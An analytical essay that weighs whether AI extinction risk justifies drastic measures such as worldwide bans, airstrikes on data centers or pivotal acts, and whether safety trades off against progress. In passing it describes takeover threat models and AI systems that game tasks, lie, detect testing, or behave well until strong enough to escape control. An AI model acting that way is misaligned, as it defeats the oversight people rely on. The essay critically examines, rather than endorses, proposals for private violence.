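# Does Taking AI Safety Seriously Call for Drastic Measures, and Does Safety Trade Off Against Progress?

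## The two questions and the range of measures at issue

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over them. Much of that work deals with familiar failures, but some deals with extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. The heads of several companies building AI are among those who have voiced alarm about this risk. That alarm has led to disputes over whether taking AI safety seriously calls for drastic measures and whether safety trades off against progress.

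One question is whether taking AI safety seriously commits a person to drastic measures. A drastic measure is a step that halts AI development by large-scale coercion, such as a worldwide ban or the destruction of the data centers where companies build AI. If advanced AI could kill everyone, such steps may seem justified. Some people accept that conclusion. Others draw it to discredit the concern, arguing that any reasoning that leads to bombing data centers must contain a mistake. Still others deny that the conclusion follows, and hold that someone can fear extinction and favor nothing harsher than a law.

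The other dispute is about whether safety and technological progress trade off, so that people get more of one only by giving up some of the other. For example, a company that spends three months testing a model before release loses three months of sales. The two may instead be complements, meaning that each makes the other easier to get or more valuable, as when customers will pay for a model only once it reliably does what they intend. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, hold that slowing it does net harm.

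The answer to one question affects the answer to the other, though people often argue them separately. If safety puts almost no burden on developers, or even helps sales, most will adopt it voluntarily and the law will only have to deal with the rest. If safe systems are much weaker or take much longer to build, a company that holds back loses ground to those that don't. Promises to hold back then tend to fail, and people who fear extinction look for an authority that can compel everyone at once. People who think extinction is very unlikely object more strongly to such measures, because they see them as giving up a great deal for very little. The two groups would therefore have much less reason to argue about force if safety and progress conflicted only slightly.

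### Why the dispute is about data centers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, while computers repeatedly adjust the numbers to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities in by hand. Building the system requires compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them, and so does running the finished system for users.

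Governments can regulate AI through its hardware for three reasons, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper from GovAI, a research center on AI policy. Training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of top-end chips, and nobody can buy or use that many without attracting notice. Chips are physical goods, so a government can give them to some parties and keep them from others. It can also count them and measure their use. Controlling access and measuring use are both easier because very few companies can make the necessary tools and chips. Governments can't control an algorithm or a dataset in the same way, since anyone who has the file can copy it.

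Data centers are large, conspicuous and full of scarce equipment, which makes them easy to regulate and also easy to attack. This largely explains how a debate about software came to include airstrikes. Regulating data centers may become less effective over time, though. As developers learn to train equally capable systems on fewer chips, a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute will miss more of those systems.

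### Why some researchers think control may fail

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The bleakest well-known view of what would happen if they succeeded comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essayist in UnHerd retells their argument, which runs roughly as follows.

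A superintelligence would have the kind of power over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, which people have nearly wiped out without meaning to. Its makers could not check its intentions by looking inside it, because they understand its numbers about as well as biologists understand DNA. Biologists can loosely link a few genes to a trait, but they cannot determine a personality from a genome. The makers also could not count on having given it the right goals. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans came to want sex and invented contraception. Training might likewise leave an AI with wants that merely overlapped with the intended ones while it was weak. And the makers would get one attempt, because although they can test weaker systems, they could not recover from a failed test of a system strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to rocketry, where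 about 30% of new rocket types explode on their first flight despite years of work on the ground.

The argument relies heavily on the comparison with evolution, which Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes. He holds that training resembles human learning far more than natural selection. If so, training would be unlikely to produce strange and dangerous values by accident. The claim that developers get only one attempt depends on how quickly an AI could go from harmless to dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think this might happen within hours. If it took years, developers would first see a long series of slightly dangerous systems and could learn from those systems' failures.

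A person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is often called their p(doom), and these estimates vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself a "boring moderate", puts the chance that AI kills everyone at under 25%. Pope and his colleague Nora Belrose, who argue that AI is easy to control, still think a catastrophic AI takeover is about 1% likely, though their figure isn't quite comparable with the others because a takeover need not kill everyone. All of these estimates are judgments, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate.

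### From company rules to private violence

The measures that people have proposed, threatened or carried out run, in rough order of severity, as follows.

1. Company standards: a developer sets its own rules for testing and safeguards, and polices itself.
2. Required testing: the law makes developers check their systems for dangerous abilities.
3. Licensing: no one may train or release a system above some threshold without a government's permission.
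4. Compute caps: governments put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a system.
5. National moratorium: one country halts a defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until some condition holds.
6. Worldwide ban: states agree to impose such a halt everywhere.
7. Ban backed by state force: the states behind a ban stand ready to destroy a data center that violates it.
8. Sabotage between rivals: one state disables another's AI project, with no shared rule to enforce.
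9. Violence by private persons: individuals attack people or property in the hope of stopping AI.

Drastic measures begin with the worldwide ban. Most of the bills now before the US Congress and most proposals from AI companies call for a national moratorium or much less. Private violence comes last in the range because no public authority backs it, even though a firebomb does far less damage than an air raid. It also fits the term "drastic measure" poorly, since a lone attacker has no prospect of halting AI development on a large scale.

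Arguments about AI often blur two distinctions that apply across this list. The first is between action by states and action by private persons. Someone can believe that governments should be ready to bomb an illegal data center without believing that a citizen may set fire to one, just as someone can support prisons without endorsing kidnapping. This distinction became urgent in April 2026, when a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts.

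The other line separates enforcing an agreed rule from attacking without one. Lawful force is force that states use under public rules, so people can know in advance when it will be used and avoid it by complying. An air raid on a data center might qualify if a treaty forbade the data center and its owners had fair warning, but not if a rival launched it simply because it feared losing the race. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban enforced as strongly as nuclear treaties, and according to UnHerd they would bomb the data centers of a country caught breaking it. But in the 2023 TIME article that made the idea notorious, Yudkowsky had in mind a country outside the agreement. That case is harder to classify, because a country that signs a treaty has accepted its terms, and it is much less clear what right the signatories have to enforce them on anyone else.

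### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Both disputes reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. The first document, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter dated March 22. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and if the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. The letter also asked policymakers for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm that AI causes.

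This was a moderate request compared with the range above. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not seek to stop all AI research or to withdraw products already on the market. The signatories also did not accept that they were asking people to give up much progress. They promised a long "AI summer", in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapted.

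The early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names within a week, and the number later passed 30,000, but no pause followed. Six months on, Max Tegmark, the physicist who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom", though he had never expected the letter to stop them. His explanation fits the link between the two disputes, which is that requests for caution fail when a company would lose its place by being cautious. But he was explaining the outcome of his own campaign, and some executives may simply have thought the letter was wrong.

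On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published the second document, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept it short to help people voice a fear that many found awkward to raise and to let them see how many others shared it. Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research underlies modern AI. Altman signed, and Platformer notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did too. The heads of three leading labs had thus publicly treated extinction as a serious risk while continuing to build AI.

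The signatories named no measure, and their comparisons don't imply a particular one. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, pointed to the world's success in cooperating against nuclear war and asked for the same level of effort. But governments have used force as well as treaties against nuclear danger. The United States, for example, bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. A reader could sign the statement with inspections, air raids, or only a research budget in mind.

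### How capable AI is in late 2026

How urgent any of this is depends partly on how close superintelligence may be. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% probability. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months for the leading models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, while work that calls for judgment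 lags behind. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

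Critics doubt that the trend is a good guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam derived those extrapolations from a broader index of AI capability, so the gap is stronger evidence against forecasts based on the chart than against METR's measurements. Meanwhile, AI has begun to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a separate METR report on Anthropic from earlier in November. METR estimated that the company's models have improved at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain probably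 comes from AI doing AI research. If that feedback strengthens, governments may have less time to try the milder measures and learn whether they are enough.

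## The argument from extinction risk to extreme measures

The inference from extinction risk to drastic measures looks like a single step, but it contains at least six separate claims, and a person who accepts the first can reject any of the rest. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. The risk is high. If nobody takes the measure, there is a substantial chance that AI kills everyone.
2. The loss would be immense.
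3. The measure lowers the risk.
4. The measure costs less than the drop in risk is worth.
5. No milder measure does as well.
6. No moral constraint forbids the measure.

If all six are true, governments should take the measure. Public debate is mostly about the first, although the third and fifth matter more in deciding which measure, if any, a worried person should support.

### How likely extinction is and how much it would cost

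Researchers at the institute Yudkowsky founded have made the fullest recent case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, they write, and they think even that is enough to justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and millions of times less deadly. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

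These answers are judgments, like every other estimate of the risk. Most respondents also gave a figure below 10%, and the question assumed that very powerful AI would exist. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) try to improve the estimate by breaking it into parts. They argue that humanity will survive only if at least one of four things happens: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that leave people alive, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals.

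Suppose each of the four has an even chance of failing and the failures are independent. The chance that all four fail is then one in sixteen, or about 6%. To bring it below 0.1%, each would have to work at least 82% of the time. Near certainty about one of them would also be enough, and a skeptic might have that if, for example, they think the science is too hard. But the failures probably aren't independent, since a system clever enough to hide its goals from its makers might also evade the people watching it, and this raises the chance that all four fail. An estimate made this way could be off by more than a factor of ten, but it still makes the first premise hard to dismiss outright.

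Few people dispute the second premise. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred mention but set aside the question of whether humanity's survival matters so much if AI descendants with moral status would carry on. Even with such descendants, 8 billion people would die. Whether to count people not yet born is more contentious and can change the size of the loss enormously.

### Why the drop in risk decides

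The third and fourth premises belong together. Let Δ be the drop in the probability of extinction that a measure brings about, L the loss if extinction happens, C the cost that the measure imposes for certain, q the chance that it causes a war, and H the harm of that war. Someone who goes by expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, should act only if

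Δ·L > C + q·H.

The numbers here are illustrative. Let L be the 8 billion people now alive, and suppose that a coercive measure cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. Suppose it also carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 1 billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. Leaving C aside, the measure saves a net 60 million lives in expectation. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, however, it saves 8 million lives in expectation against the same 20 million deaths, a net loss of 12 million. The measure breaks even if it cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

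That calculation doesn't include the probability of extinction itself. The probability limits how large Δ can be, since no measure can remove more risk than there is, but a high probability doesn't make a measure effective. To lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a measure has to remove a fortieth of a 10% risk or a quarter of a 1% risk. So someone with a p(doom) of 1% could consistently support a drastic measure that worked very well, and someone with a p(doom) of 90% should reject one that did nothing.

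Yudkowsky (2026) makes this point about private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, using the example of a parent whose child may have cancer. It doesn't matter how sure the parent is of the diagnosis, he writes, because "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer." He thinks Δ is close to zero for anything that stops only one company or one researcher, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would find the missing piece a few months later.

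Stopping AI development in a whole country achieves more, but perhaps not much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce a pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would save nobody, because everyone would just die slightly later. This is true only if the extra time is useless. Scher and colleagues, who share most of his outlook, accept that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially", because researchers could use the time to work on safety. A partial halt may therefore have some value. But this doesn't support the case for a lone attacker, who barely delays anyone and turns the public against the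 cause, so his Δ may well be negative.

The angriest objections are about the costs. Haldar, in *AI doomers will doom us*, calls it crazy to risk an actual nuclear war to prevent a theoretical catastrophe. But the war in this argument is hypothetical too, and the condition weights both by their probabilities. Haldar's objection is stronger if those who favor force have set q too low. A nuclear-armed state that had never signed the treaty might take an ultimatum for a bluff, or refuse because giving in would invite more demands. It might also hide its data centers and speed up its work, which would raise q and lower Δ. In the illustrative case with a one-point drop, the measure is no longer worthwhile if the chance of war exceeds 8%.

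Yudkowsky answers with a case in which North Korea builds an unmonitored data center from stolen chips. He doubts North Korea would respond to a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, and he thinks very plain warnings beforehand would make a strike less likely to be needed. Even if it would respond that way, he would not let fear of nuclear retaliation break an arrangement that protected all life on Earth. That last step is sound only if the arrangement does protect everyone and would collapse without the strike, and both conditions are claims about Δ.

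C is easy to underestimate. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, would hurt industry and financial markets, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. Haldar expects much worse. He argues that because developers could also train AI on ordinary processors, enforcers would end up monitoring every kind of computation, every chip factory and every large use of electricity.

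The treaty as drafted is narrower, requiring monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its drafters also think the present course carries more danger of tyranny than the treaty does, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. But their own figures partly support Haldar. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, or about 240-fold over five years. They concede that if this continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. For this reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips, so a long ban must either become more intrusive or limit what scientists may study.

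### Four assumptions that select the measure

A measure can pass the test above and still be the wrong choice, because a milder one may do better. The drastic measure in the example saved a net 60 million lives, but a milder one that cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points, with no chance of war, would save 64 million. Haldar thinks history offers many such options, and cites the 1975 conference at Asilomar where biologists agreed on their own rules for gene splicing. Countries frightened enough to risk war over a data center would also be frightened enough to spend heavily on safety research and cut off a rogue state's chips, and those steps might remove much of the risk that the war was meant to address.

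Whether they would depends on four assumptions: how likely catastrophe is, whether a technical fix can come in time, whether one data center anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe, and whether there will be warning. Cappelen and colleagues likewise argue that people who disagree about how humanity will survive should favor different policies. The table gives some combinations of the four assumptions and the measure each would support.

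| Chance of catastrophe | Technical fix in time? | One data center enough? | Warning? | Measure supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely | A worldwide ban now, backed by state force |
| 10% | Unlikely | Yes | Likely | Required testing now, with a worldwide ban ready for the first alarm |
| 10% | Likely, given a few more years | Yes | Unlikely | A moratorium of a few years in the leading countries |
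| 10% | Unlikely | No | Likely | National licensing and better defenses |
| 0.01% | Either | Either | Either | Company standards and required testing |

In the last row, even a measure that removed the whole risk would save only 800,000 expected lives, far too few to justify the 2% chance of war in the example. In the other rows, the likelihood stays the same but the measure still changes.

Scher and colleagues accept all four assumptions behind the first row. On the technical fix, they point out that developers still cannot stop users from tricking today's models into giving forbidden answers, or stop the models from gaming their tasks and lying, and they expect far harder problems with stronger systems. Some companies hope that AI will do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve the problem may not be safe to use. They grant that the plan might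 work if companies acted with far more caution than they do now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Someone who gives the plan a 70% chance of working would see much less reason for a halt lasting decades.

The third assumption makes the measure global. If a superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, Yudkowsky argues, then a country that bans it at home gains little while data centers remain legal in Iceland. Scher and colleagues doubt that well-defended countries with strong AI of their own could contain a rogue system, because attack may take far fewer resources than defense for some technologies, such as biological weapons, and they think one such technology is enough. The case for this assumption is weaker than for the other three because it depends on weapons that no one has yet seen an AI build, and on how far ahead of the defenders a single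 project could get.

Governments may not get a clear warning before a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability, and Yudkowsky adds that recent models usually detect when people are testing them. Sterri and Skjelbred describe the worst case, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. Even a real accident might not be a useful warning. If it killed only a few people, companies could call it a glitch that they had fixed, and if it nearly killed everyone, the response might come too late. If clear warnings are likely, though, there is a strong case for waiting, since governments could avoid a ban that proved unnecessary. Waiting also makes a ban harder to enforce, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime.

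### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

So far L has been the number of people now alive, 8 billion. Some writers also count everyone who might ever live. Haldar cites an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that 10^58 minds could exist over the life of the universe, and he accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of using that future to excuse suffering today. With L at 10^58, a measure certain to kill a billion people would pass the test if it lowered the probability of extinction by just over one part in 10^49.

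Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that, however tiny a probability and however large a guaranteed value, that probability of some even larger value is better. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research with a minuscule chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence in the far future. The research has the higher expected value, no matter how small the chance. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a version about losses, which fits extinction. It holds that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse.

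This is hard to avoid, though most people find it absurd. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that works less than one time in 10^21, and dies that night.

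One can avoid this result by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. One can also refuse some trade along the way, giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The natural reason for refusing is that additional good counts for less as the total grows. But then, as Wilkinson points out, the right choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, because past lives are part of the total. A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* also describes a middle position, permissivism, which leaves some of these choices unranked.

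Scher and colleagues do not need to settle any of this, since a 10% risk isn't tiny and 8 billion lives are enough for their argument. But Δ, the change in risk from a particular action, can be tiny even when the risk isn't. One country's raid on one data center might change the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, and anyone who defends the raid by appealing to 10^58 future minds is relying on fanaticism after all.

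Counting the future also increases the potential loss from the war. If L is large enough, C and ordinary war deaths become negligible, and only the extinction risks on each side of the condition matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2% chance of war came with a 5% chance that the war ended humanity. The measure would then add 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, as much as the weaker measure in the earlier example removed.

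### Moral constraints on harming people for good ends

A measure could be wrong even if its expected benefits outweigh its harms. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people would live. If a similar constraint forbids killing the night staff of a data center, the sixth premise is false, and the argument fails even if the other five are true.

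Sterri and Skjelbred apply this thought to Cappelen and colleagues' argument that it might be better to let some AI accidents happen and then use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a goal that may never be achieved and may not be necessary. The same doubt applies to air raids, which would kill identifiable people now to prevent deaths that might never have occurred.

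However, they don't treat the constraint as absolute. Their own plan is to let automation put people out of work so that angry workers will demand a ban. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it by arguing that society already lets firms replace workers with machines, partly because almost everyone gains in the long run. Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints also think the constraints give way when enough lives are at stake, and 8 billion would be enough if anything is. For these philosophers, the question is then whether the measure would save those lives. If Δ is small or doubtful, a government can't justify killing people by the size of the catastrophe, because the killing probably had no effect on it.

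The ethics of war offers a closer precedent than surgery. Just war theory, the traditional thinking about when fighting is permissible, generally rules out preventive war, which a state launches against a threat that has not yet taken shape. *The Changing Nature of War and the Permissibility of Preventive Military Action*, a student thesis from Leiden University, argues that weapons of mass destruction have made this rule outdated. The case for an exception is easy to see when waiting for an attack would mean acting too late. But aggressors commonly claim to be acting preventively, and an exception for AI would rest on forecasts that differ among experts by a factor of a hundred. A treaty helps by giving fair warning, because owners who ignore such a warning bear much of the responsibility for what follows.

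### When many actors can each act alone

A government that has considered all six premises and believes them should still ask why other governments, with much the same information, have held back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that affects even well-meaning actors. When many actors can each take a step alone, and each judges its value with some error, the one who most overrates it is the most likely to act. In the paper's example, twenty nations could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody.

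If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability P that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 20 actors and a 5% chance of error each, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, if their errors are independent. The chance that at least one acts is about 64%. Real governments read the same reports and share many of the same mistakes, which would bring the figure below 64%, though never below 5%.

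Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, enough to remove the bias. They can pool their information before deciding. They can also estimate what the act is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it a mistake, much as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the fact that the winner has usually overestimated the prize. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought," as the three philosophers put it, by leaving the decision to a vote or a law while keeping their own opinion.

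They acknowledge the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among his colleagues. They reply that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that other pressures toward obedience may have been so strong in the past that the curse did some good by offsetting them.

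In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essayist on the forum LessWrong finds this too weak, and lists Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman among people who did great good by acting alone. The examples are fair, but they give little support to a first strike. Schindler and Tubman rescued people, and Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The essayist also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

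The curse applies equally to the companies and states that are building AI. If twenty developers each decide whether superintelligence is safe to build, the most optimistic of them will build it, and the hope of profit makes developers more likely to err than the altruists in the model. The curse also applies to a state that blocks a treaty everyone else wants, since Bostrom and colleagues show that the same mathematics describes a lone veto, with the sign reversed. Obeying national law does not solve the problem either, because the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to permit it, whether the project is to build a superintelligence or to prevent one with an air raid.

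## Proposals to halt AI by force, from one actor's intervention to an enforced treaty

Developers, like governments, might act alone to stop AI. In 2022, some people who feared extinction from AI were discussing a plan in which the first developer to build and control a very powerful AI would use it to stop everyone else from building one, a step they called a pivotal act. Yudkowsky, whose writing made the idea well known, later argued for a treaty from much the same premises.

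### One developer stops all the others

He set out those premises in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects five other developers to be able to build an AI that could destroy the world about two years after the leading developer can. Holding back would gain the leader only a little time. Building only a weak, harmless AI wouldn't help either, he argues, because it wouldn't stop a careless rival six months later. He concludes that the leader has to take one large action, while still ahead, that prevents anyone else from building a lethal system.

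His usual example was "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the world's AI chips. He didn't advocate this, since an AI that hunted down every chip would be needlessly hard to make safe. He used it as a stand-in to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and he picked an example he could disown because he thought the public would refuse to discuss any real candidate. The plan's main weakness is that an AI able to destroy every chip could also kill everyone if its makers had got its goals wrong, and Yudkowsky knew of no weaker act that would be enough. So the plan depends on a safe and very powerful AI, which in his view nobody knows how to build.

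Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objected to the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AI could cause extinction, and that if the world let unsafe projects run, one of them probably would. He had heard at least a dozen people seriously conclude from this that the leading developer should shut down the others by force, but he didn't think it followed. He argued that long before a company had an AI strong enough to do this, it would have weaker ones with startling abilities. It could show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could help regulate the field.

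Critch also thought that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act would do damage. A company that planned one would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and as the staff grew they would start to distrust each other. Departing employees would tell rivals about the plan, and the rivals, fearing for their property and perhaps their lives, would race harder and take more risks. If the company won the race, its staff would feel pressure to use their weapon before anyone could stop them. Most of this harm would occur even if the company never carried out the act, which makes this a stronger objection than the act's illegality. These are predictions, however, and Critch had no example to observe, since none of the successful labs seemed to hold such a plan, as he noted with relief.

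He did not oppose destroying hardware as such. He thought humanity should develop ways to disable chips in an emergency, for instance if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, but he wanted someone other than the AI companies to control them. Otherwise one group would decide for everybody, which is the situation that produces the unilateralist's curse.

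Defenders of the pivotal act replied that Critch had left out the hard part. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* wrote that people who favor such an act are picturing a world like the present, in which most institutions aren't worried about extinction, and that in that world "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, offered an alternative in which many institutions take many smaller steps that together make the world safe. One example was a worldwide network of devices that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a plan can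 seem less frightening just because it is vague.

Another participant thought Critch's idea of safety was too narrow. When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests but allowed far more harm from the virus. A careful developer that renounced force might make the same kind of mistake. This is a good point if a pivotal act would probably work, but the people in the discussion disagreed widely about that. One of them gave a 2 to 5% chance that a planned pivotal act would turn out to be the solution.

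Yudkowsky's questions show that Critch's alternative also relies on coercion, so the remaining dispute is over who should do the coercing and under what rules. The questions don't justify the pivotal act, because a company with an untested superintelligence would be a worse enforcer than almost any government.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in 2023

Yudkowsky had allowed for one way out in 2022. He wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger, unless progress in hardware and software both came to a complete halt across the whole Earth. Nine months later he proposed roughly that, in an article for TIME on March 29, 2023. He had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought six months was far too short. Making superhuman AI safe, he guessed, could easily take thirty years. He asked for the following instead:

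- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces
- the closure of all large clusters of AI chips
- a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a system, which would fall over the years as algorithms improved
- immediate agreements between countries, to keep the banned work from moving abroad
- tracking of every AI chip sold
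- force as a backstop. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He did not expect any government to agree. In a note two days later, he called the policy a horrible last resort and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

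People on both sides have misreported this passage. Opponents often quote Yudkowsky as calling for "bombing data centers". He never wrote those words, as he complains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. An airstrike on a data center is a bombing, so the paraphrase isn't absurd, but it leaves out that states would carry out the strike, and only to protect a worldwide halt already in force. Someone who knew only the misquotation could easily think he wanted a person with a truck bomb to attack today's data centers.

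He is also wrongly quoted as proposing "nuking" data centers. In a later note to the TIME article, he wrote that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He was referring to the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after a conventional strike. His original wording contributed to the confusion because it does not specify who would use nuclear weapons first.

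Some of his defenders describe the proposal as milder than it was. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, debated the passage with the engineer John Alioto in April 2026. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira says airstrikes are one unfortunate possible outcome of the policy, which would happen only if somebody violated an internationally agreed treaty. He therefore thinks it is misleading to describe the whole policy as a call for violence. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position. He said that the passage makes no exception for allies or for countries that never signed the treaty, and that people work in data centers.

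Alioto is right about the text, which refers to a country "outside the agreement". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* had made the same point in 2023, arguing that attacking a country whether or not it signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded much of this at the time, agreeing that most international agreements bind only their signatories and calling a threat against anyone else "extraordinary". Shapira is still right that if every country complied, no one would fire a shot.

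### How an enforced ban would work

The 2023 article proposed no mechanism for any of this. Yudkowsky and Soares went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their institute, MIRI, has drafted two versions of a treaty. One of them, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book. The book gives eight top-end chips as a clearly safe number for anyone to hold without supervision, and the draft treaty allows 16. Owners of larger clusters would have to move their chips to sites where inspectors could monitor them. Existing AI services could keep running there, which is a large concession from Yudkowsky, who in 2023 wanted every large cluster closed.

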